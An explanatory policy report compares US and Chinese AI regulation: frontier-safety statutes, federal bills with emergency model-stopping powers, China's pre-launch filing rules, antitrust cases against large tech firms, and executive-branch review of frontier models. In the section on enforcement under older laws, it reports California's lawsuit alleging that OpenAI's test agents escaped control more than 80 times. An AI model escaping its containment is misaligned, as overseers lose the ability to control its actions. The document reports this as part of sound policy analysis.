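The order does not cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress forbade states to regulate prices and routes. Under the order, the Justice Department must sue and win to block a state law. A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would still face California's penalties.

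The Colorado case shows how the strategy works. xAI sued in April 2026 to stop SB24-205, arguing in part that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says. The Justice Department joined two weeks later and argued that the law compels discrimination by race and sex. That argument depends on the law's provisions on discrimination, so it would be of little use against a law that only requires safety reports.

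Supporters of pre-emption say that 50 different laws would slow American companies down while China catches up. Liz Shuler, a union leader, and Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, reply in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that states have protected people while Congress did nothing. The argument about differing state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. It would become stronger if New York's regulator added rules that California doesn't have.

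### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use AI. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirements would have expired at the same time as the restriction on states unless Congress renewed them.

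Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By mid-September, the House had not voted on any of these bills.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to let licensed outside organisations judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

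The bill would also let the secretary of commerce stop a model in an emergency.

1. The secretary decides provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and serves an order on the developer. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, must show the developer the evidence, and bears the burden of proof.
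3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. To continue, the secretary needs a written finding of fact and issues a final order. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
5. The developer can then sue in the federal court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill puts a power of direction inside a general rule, with far more procedure than the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 had, which lasted 18 days. But courts could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An order that also lasted 18 days could end before the hearing was due to finish, without any judge having examined the evidence.

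Another clause, which may matter even more to companies, would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

The Senate has got no further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block models and pre-empt state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations had stalled. On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican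 objection* (Belmore, 2026).

Rand Paul had stopped another bill in the same way on 16 September. It would have required advanced models to have an emergency "kill switch" operated by the company. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions. One senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so neither result shows how a full vote would go.

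Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Her version would let California keep stricter rules, which would remove most of what the industry hoped to gain from the bargain. President Trump could also veto the bill.

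### Using older laws

Officials can act against AI companies without a law specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena only demands information, but answering one takes time and money even if the FTC never brings a case.

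On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of all the incidents.

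Bonta's two claims rest on California's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is brought directly under SB 53. He probably chose these claims for their remedies, since he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines might be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, 80 violations would come to $400,000, although a court might count many more if it treated each misled customer separately.

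OpenAI answers that every major laboratory has this problem and that the suit singles it out. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because nuisance law set no standard in advance for how strong a test environment had to be. But a company that promises the public strict control can reasonably expect someone to check whether it has kept that promise.

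### China's check before launch

China's central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC, China's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model for research or for its own staff does not have to file it, so the Measures would not have covered an accident like the one at OpenAI either. The procedure before a launch is roughly as follows.

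1. The company decides whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice almost any public chatbot could.
2. It assesses the service against a technical standard. The February 2024 version lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also put test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must pass.
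3. It sends the CAC's provincial office the assessment, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Provincial officials review the papers and test the model themselves. They can send it back for changes.
5. The national CAC reviews the application. If it agrees, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
6. After the launch, the company must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it, and explain its data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

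Most of the content the standard forbids is political. A model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. To limit excessive caution, it can refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total passed 600 in late 2025. These numbers suggest that the system delays products more than it prevents them, but they don't show how many applicants gave up or what successful applicants removed from their models.

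Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. One label must be visible or audible to users, and another in the file's metadata must identify the provider. Platforms that distribute the material must check for the metadata label and warn their users. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendments add the law's first provisions on AI, which commit the state to supporting research and computing power and to monitoring risks more closely. They also raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

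### Notice, discretion and appeal

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Bill | In force since August 2023 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Public services that could influence opinion |
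| Main duty | Publish safety plans and report incidents | The same | The same, plus audits and outside assessment | Pass an assessment before launch |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company | The company, except in an emergency | In effect, the regulator |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

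Companies in both countries get notice of the general rules. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act a year and a half before it applies, and the CAC published a draft of its 2023 measures for comment and softened some of it. But Chinese companies are less able to predict decisions about themselves. A Californian developer can tell from the statute whether it has complied. In China, a developer can check the requirements that depend on counting test answers, but the measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", and officials decide what that means for a particular chatbot.

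Officials use this discretion before the product is released to the public, when the company has most to lose from a dispute. The measures set no deadline for an answer. The Chinese name for the procedure means "filing", which suggests that the company only has to submit a form, but a company that launches without the CAC's acceptance risks suspension.

A refused applicant in China can in principle appeal to a higher authority or go to court, but in practice it has far more reason to change the model and apply again. In the United States, California has to sue before it can collect a fine under SB 53, and the developer can defend itself in court. This protects the company well but has a drawback for the public, since a court may rule years after a dangerous model was released.

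### Capture and cost

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, a failure known as capture. California's law became weaker on its way through the legislature. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added several exemptions, and required some incidents to be reported only if they cause harm. New York's penalties fell by the same proportion. Lobbying may explain these changes, but some of them also made vague duties clearer, which Hochul gave as her reason for wanting amendments. The lower penalties alone don't show whether capture occurred.

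Developers could also influence audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would hire the organisations that assess them, and an organisation that often gave poor assessments might lose customers. To limit this risk, the bill includes licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government study of the auditors' independence. But it would also protect licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, which removes one reason to be strict.

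President Trump was openly suspicious when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A common version of this suspicion is that large companies want rules that only they can afford. If safety staff, tests and audits cost $5 million a year, compliance would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 25 per cent at a startup with $20 million.

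American lawmakers have responded with size thresholds. The same cost would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and smaller frontier developers have only the lighter duties. A rule that binds only the largest companies can't easily protect them from small competitors, which is a good argument for taking a company's size into account.

China's filing rules have no exemption for small companies, so a startup with its own public chatbot faces the same assessment as Alibaba. The startup can avoid most of the work by building on a model that has already passed, which requires only a simpler registration with the provincial office. Many small firms can afford that route, but it makes them customers of the larger developers whose models they would otherwise compete with.

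## Using competition law against powerful technology companies

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, can reduce a company's size or limit what the company does with it, whereas AI laws with size thresholds take that size as given. Both the United States and China allow a company to be large and to win nearly all the customers, but they forbid a dominant company to keep its position by shutting competitors out. American officials have to convince a judge that this has happened, while China's market regulator, SAMR, decides for itself and the company can sue afterwards.

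### The four steps of a case

The US case against Google's search engine, which the Justice Department filed in October 2020, went through every step. The department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the findings. It is one side's account, but it quotes the judge, Amit Mehta, at length.

1. Define the market. Officials ask which products customers would accept as substitutes. The narrower the market, the larger the company looks in it. Google argued that specialised sites, such as Expedia for travel, compete with it for the searches that earn money. Mehta found that people use those sites alongside a general search engine, which alone can answer every sort of question.
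2. Show dominance. Google had 89 per cent of US searches and nearly 95 per cent on mobile devices. A high share means little if newcomers can easily enter, so Mehta also looked at the cost of building a search engine, Google's hold on distribution and the strength of its brand.
3. Show abuse. In 2021 Google paid browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion to make it the preset search engine. About half of US searches went through those presets, which few users change. Competitors therefore had fewer searches to learn from. Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect the user data that Google used from 13 months. Google could still have defended the contracts by proving that they had benefits for competition, but Mehta accepted none of its justifications.
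4. Choose a remedy. A fine takes money and leaves the company's position alone. A conduct rule bans certain contracts or practices. Forced sharing gives competitors something the company gained through the abuse, such as data. A break-up makes the company sell part of its business. In the United States, a more drastic remedy needs stronger evidence that the abuse caused the dominance. Mehta chose conduct rules and forced sharing. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because he found the causal link too weak.

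Officials would find it hard to define a market and show that an AI developer dominates it. Several companies sell general-purpose models, the lead changes within months, and none has a market share comparable to Google's in search. Nvidia would be a more natural starting point because of its share of AI processors, but officials would still have to prove that it had abused its position.

### What the Google judgment means for AI products

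AI chatbots hardly came up in the 2023 trial on whether Google had broken the law. By the 2025 hearing on remedies they had become central, and an Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more than existing search engines did. Judge Mehta therefore wrote the remedies to prevent Google from promoting its Gemini chatbot with the tactics it had used for search.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts Google's contracts in several ways:

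- Google cannot make a phone manufacturer install Gemini in order to get the Google Play app store.
- It cannot pay a manufacturer or carrier to leave out a competitor's AI product.
- Any contract that pays for placing Gemini on devices must end within a year.
- If Google pays Apple or another browser developer for a default position, the contract must let that company promote other AI products.

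Google must also share some of what it gained with competitors that qualify. It must give them data about the web pages in its index and at least two deliveries of data about how people use its search engine, and it can charge no more than the extra cost of supplying the data. These competitors can also show Google's search results to their own users for five years. Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained language models. An AI company can qualify if it plans to invest and compete in search or against search engines.

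Under the judgment, a competitor can use Google's results to answer at most 40 per cent of its US queries in the first year. The limit then falls each year to push the competitor to build its own index.

This arrangement gives officials some power. The Justice Department and the states, advised by a five-member technical committee, decide whether a competitor qualifies. A company that poses a risk to national security cannot qualify, which would probably exclude Chinese developers. This condition could also worry an American developer in a dispute with the government, although the court supervises the arrangement.

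The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. By late May Google had not had to hand over any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that the committee had not yet set licence terms, privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualifying. Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reports that the committee told the court in November that AI companies could receive Google's search results with a block on "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answers on those results. An AI company could then presumably display Google's links but not have its model write answers from them, which is probably the use it wants most.

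Both sides have appealed. Google says it won its customers by having the better product. It also objects to giving data to companies such as OpenAI, arguing that these companies are succeeding without help and that their products did not exist during the period the case covered. The government answers that AI companies lack search data just as other newcomers do, and that Google itself proposed applying the contract rules to AI. Google is right that OpenAI is succeeding without help, but even a rich company cannot easily buy years of records of what people searched for and clicked on.

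In its own appeal, the government challenges Mehta's decision to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the contracts are short and not exclusive. Suppose that the default position on a phone brings in $100 of advertising for Google but only $60 for a smaller search engine, which has less data and fewer advertisers. Google can offer the manufacturer $61 and keep $39, and the competitor cannot match the offer without making a loss. One-year contracts would let the competitor bid again each year, but it would keep losing for the same reason. Mehta accepted that the payments could weaken his remedies, but he feared that banning them would hurt phone and browser companies. The government argues that he had to decide first what would restore competition and only then consider other companies' losses.

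A ban might also fail to move users away from Google. If the manufacturer kept Google as the default because customers liked it, Google would have the same users and save $61. A ban would work best where the payment is the main reason for choosing Google. It might also encourage Apple to build its own search engine, which Mehta found Google's payments had discouraged.

Some critics think the remedies have already failed. The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues this in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. Gemini's growth is weak evidence by itself, since a good product would also grow quickly. Critics would need to show how many people use Gemini because it came preset on their phone.

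Another judge has since also found that Google held an illegal monopoly, in a separate case about its advertising technology that the Justice Department filed in January 2023. MLex's *US DOJ's Woodward says Google adtech remedy order is success* (2026) reports that the judge refused to break up the advertising business and ordered changes in conduct, so neither case has led to a breakup of Google.

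### Why the case against Meta failed

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It said the company had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. If the FTC had won, the court could have forced Meta to sell both.

The case failed at the first two steps. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently has a monopoly. Whether Meta had one when it bought the two apps did not matter for this purpose, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Boasberg wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* that treating social networking and social media as separate markets might once have made sense but no longer did. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports his finding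 that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had developed nearly identical features, and that users treated TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps.

The delay therefore helped Meta. The longer a case takes, the more likely it is that new competitors appear and that the market defined in the complaint no longer matches what people use. Delay would be an even greater problem in AI cases. A complaint filed in 2026 about the market for chatbots might come to trial in 2031, when people could be using AI in a very different form.

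The ruling also means that if a company buys a young competitor and the market changes ten years later, the purchase may have harmed customers for most of that decade without any remedy. Officials could prevent this by challenging purchases early, but they would then have to predict which small companies will become important. The FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012 and allowed it.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026 and maintains that Meta held an illegal monopoly for over a decade. Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the federal appeals court in Washington will hear both this case and the Google search case in January 2027.

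### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

The biggest cloud companies have mostly invested in leading AI developers without buying them outright, which makes the usual merger review harder to apply. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

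In January 2025, the FTC's staff published their report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. The staff found that the contracts gave the cloud companies, to varying degrees, a share of the developers' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted, and some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Some cloud companies also received confidential technical and business information.

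Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, and the developer commits to spending $3 billion of it on that company's servers. Only $1 billion is left for anything else. The investor gets a stake in the developer and a customer, while a competing cloud company loses the chance to serve that customer. The developer also adapts its software to the investor's systems, which makes it more expensive to switch later.

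A strong defence of the same contracts is that, without these investments, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to Google. The staff said that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud providers and give the investors sensitive information. The staff did not conclude that any contract was illegal.

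The study ended with that report and does not appear to have led to a lawsuit against any of the three partnerships. Some of the partnerships' terms have changed anyway. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

Sitaraman and Narechania suggest a general rule that bars cloud companies from also selling AI models, instead of lawsuits over individual abuses after they happen. The rule would be easy to enforce, because officials would only have to check whether a cloud company sells models. It would also be drastic, since it would separate Google's laboratory from the cloud business that provides its compute. A milder version would let cloud companies keep their models but require them to offer every developer the same terms. Regulators would then have to monitor prices, waiting times and access to the best chips.

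### China's campaign against platform companies

From 2020 to 2023 China's government acted against nearly all of its large internet companies. It began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company that grew out of the online retailer Alibaba. Ant planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after selling shares for more than $34 billion, a world record. On 24 October Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who controlled Ant, said in a speech that China's financial regulators were stifling innovation. Four financial authorities summoned him and Ant's managers on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, citing changes in the regulatory environment.

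In December the Communist Party's leaders called for stronger action against monopolies and the "disorderly expansion of capital". SAMR opened an investigation of Alibaba on 24 December. The regulator defined the market as online retail platforms in China and found that Alibaba had handled more than 60 per cent of sales by value in every year from 2015 to 2019. The law presumes that a company is dominant if its market share is at least 50 per cent. SAMR found that Alibaba had abused its dominance through a practice known as "choose one of two", in which it forbade merchants to open shops on competing platforms and punished those who did, for instance by ranking them lower in searches.

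SAMR announced the fine on 10 April 2021. The law allowed between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous year's sales, and SAMR chose 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China:

0.04 × 455.7 billion yuan ≈ 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

The fine could have ranged from about 4.6 billion yuan to about 45.6 billion. The actual fine equalled about 15 days of domestic sales. SAMR also told Alibaba to end the practice and to file compliance reports for three years. Alibaba accepted the decision and did not challenge it in court.

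Three days later SAMR, the internet regulator CAC and the tax authority called in 34 platform companies and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. In July SAMR stopped Tencent from merging two video-game streaming sites and made it give up exclusive music rights. In October it fined Meituan, a food-delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan for exclusive contracts with restaurants.

Didi, the largest Chinese ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly suggested a delay. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove the company's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it 8.0 billion yuan for breaking cybersecurity and data laws. The company could not register new users again until January 2023.

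The campaign officially ended in July 2023, when the authorities fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan for breaking financial and consumer-protection rules. They said that platform companies had corrected most of the serious problems in their financial businesses and that supervision would now be routine. A few days later, Premier Li Qiang met executives of the large platforms and promised them support.

### Competition law or direction under its name

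Chinese officials spoke of monopolies throughout the campaign, but several of the most damaging acts had nothing to do with competition law.

| Act | Legal basis | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Ant's share sale, 2020 | Securities and financial rules | Direction |
| Alibaba fine, 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | Competition law |
| Summons of 34 companies, 2021 | Mixed, with no formal case against most of them | Guidance backed by a threat, close to direction |
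| Tencent's merger and music rights, 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | Competition law |
| Meituan fine, 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | Competition law |
| Removal of Didi's app and later fine, 2021–2022 | Cybersecurity and data laws | Direction, followed by a penalty under general rules |
| Ant fine, 2023 | Financial and consumer-protection rules | Penalty under general rules |

Alibaba, Meituan, Didi and Ant paid about 36.8 billion yuan in these fines, including 21.7 billion under competition law. These figures exclude the companies' largest losses, such as those from the share sale that Ant never held and the year and a half when Didi could not sign up customers.

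The Alibaba decision applied genuine competition law. SAMR defined a market, measured Alibaba's share of it, identified a practice that would be suspect in many countries, and set a penalty within existing legal limits. But the timing was political. Competitors had complained about "choose one of two" for years, and SAMR opened the case seven weeks after officials stopped Ant's share sale. It is possible to accept the legal reasoning and still doubt that SAMR would have acted when it did without a signal from the party leadership.

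Payments that no regulator ordered are harder to classify. In September 2021 Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan by 2025 on "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's slogan for reducing inequality. The amount was more than five times the fine, and no published decision required it. But Alibaba had just been investigated, and had good reason to think that giving the money would be safer than not giving it.

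American officials can also use antitrust law as a pretext. A president could threaten a merger review to punish a company for statements he dislikes. The company could at least make officials define the relevant market and prove an abuse in court, although it might prefer to settle rather than spend years in litigation.

### Months in China, years in the United States

| Case | Formal start | First decision with a remedy, or dismissal | Time | Later review |
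|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | December 2020 | April 2021 | 3½ months | None sought |
| Meituan | April 2021 | October 2021 | 5½ months | None sought |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months | Appeals pending |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Appeal pending |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months | Open to appeal |

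The table understates how long the United States takes, because it counts from the lawsuit and omits the investigation before it. In the search case, the final judgment took another three months after the remedies decision. Measured from the start of each case, that judgment took more than 17 times as long as the Alibaba fine.

Because SAMR acted quickly, merchants could sell on competing platforms while those platforms still mattered, but nobody independent tested the regulator's evidence. Meta, by contrast, persuaded a judge that the FTC had defined the market wrongly. If an American agency had been able to act as quickly as SAMR, it might have broken up Meta in 2021 on a theory that a court later rejected, although the theory may still have been true in 2021.

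American officials could shorten cases while still leaving the decisions to courts. Judges can order temporary measures during a trial, and legislators can pass general rules on specific practices, such as exclusive default contracts, so that officials no longer have to define a market and prove dominance in each case. A case has taken too long if the remedy has to be redesigned for products that did not exist when the case began. This happened in the Google search case, and although Judge Mehta handled it sensibly, the delay still gave Google five more years before any remedy.

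### Do countries need large national companies?

Large technology companies often answer competition cases by pointing to China. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 US Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Google said in 2025 that the Justice Department's proposed remedies would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

The argument against break-ups is stronger in AI than in social media. Google can pay the high cost of training from its search profits, and a break-up could leave each part too small to do so. Chinese companies would not face the same limits, and a lead of some months could disappear during a badly handled reorganisation. Corrigan accepts part of this argument, noting that large companies spend more on research and compete more effectively abroad, and that too much competition can reduce innovation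 by leaving companies with less profit to invest.

His reply is that protected companies become complacent. Researchers have found that large companies get less from each dollar of research spending than small ones, and that they tend to improve existing products while small companies more often produce disruptive ones. He also fears a "digital monoculture", in which a few American developers all build ever-larger language models and miss what others are doing. He takes the success of DeepSeek's cheap models as a warning, and thinks a more varied American industry might have produced such a competitor at home. That is possible, but a shortage of advanced chips, which no American company faced, also pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency.

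The history of AT&T supports the reply better. A 1956 settlement with the government required the telephone monopoly to license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, without charge. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15 per cent, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. The settlement also helped start the American semiconductor industry. But monopoly profits had paid for many of the patented inventions, so the case is better evidence for forced sharing than for a break-up.

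Sitaraman and Narechania also argue that relying on one or two suppliers is a security risk, because it leaves a country exposed if a factory closes, a cloud provider is attacked or a widely used model has a serious fault. A national champion can therefore weaken a country in the contest that is supposed to justify having one.

The strength of the champion argument depends on the remedy. It is a serious objection to separating an AI laboratory from the business that pays for it, but a weak one to a rule that lets Samsung install a competitor's chatbot, because that rule would not take away Google's chips or researchers. The current ranking of models is mixed evidence for the argument. Anthropic, founded in 2021, leads far older and larger companies, which suggests that newcomers matter, but it relied on money and compute from Amazon and Google.

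China's leaders have also had to balance control of their largest companies against their need for them. In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with entrepreneurs. Alibaba is now one of the developers China relies on to keep up with the United States. The fine did not prevent that, but it was worth only 15 days of sales, so its effect is weak evidence of what a break-up would have done.

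## Asking for voluntary cooperation in the United States

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have relied on requests and agreed commitments to influence leading AI developers, though with very different amounts of pressure behind them. A White House request can change a large American technology company's plans within a day, without a statute, a hearing or a judge, while a competition case against such a company takes about five years.

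### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let testers attack their models before release, to share information about dangers, to protect their model weights from theft and to report what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and created no way to monitor the companies.

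In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) monitored the companies themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

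The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple last with four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored nothing. (The paper's main text gives 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored nothing and none got full marks.)

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies may therefore keep voluntary promises best when they also suit their business. But the scores measure what companies published, and a company that guards its model weights well has a reason not to publish the details. The researchers also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

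Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check whether companies keep them.

### How the June 2026 order came about

The Trump administration also began with agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements with the centre's predecessor.

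The White House then drafted an executive order that would give the NSA a leading role in the testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the 21 May signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down.

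Trump signed a slimmer version on 2 June. The Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* credits the signing to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks. Sacks had dropped his opposition once officials cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

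In the months that followed, senior officials met almost daily to discuss the risks of AI, and regularly called executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech executives also put pressure on the government. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled.

Guidance made this way can change quickly, which is useful when models improve every few months. It also favours people who can reach the president directly. A small developer or a hospital that depends on an AI model has no draft to comment on or hearing to attend.

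### What Executive Order 14409 offers

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a framework with roughly these stages:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, on the basis of a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
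2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30-day limit applies only to the second stage, and the order sets no limit on the partner stage. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

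The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement applies only to the powers that section 3 might have created, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order.

Section 5 also says that nobody can enforce the order in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit. The order doesn't explain what happens if the 30 days run out before officials and the developer agree. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could apparently release its model anyway, but would know that it risked legal and financial retaliation.

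### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on earlier reports and a person familiar with the briefing.

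The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

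The limit on employees would fill a gap in most proposed rules, which let a company use a dangerous model internally for months before release. But it could be expensive for a developer that relies on its newest model to write code and do research.

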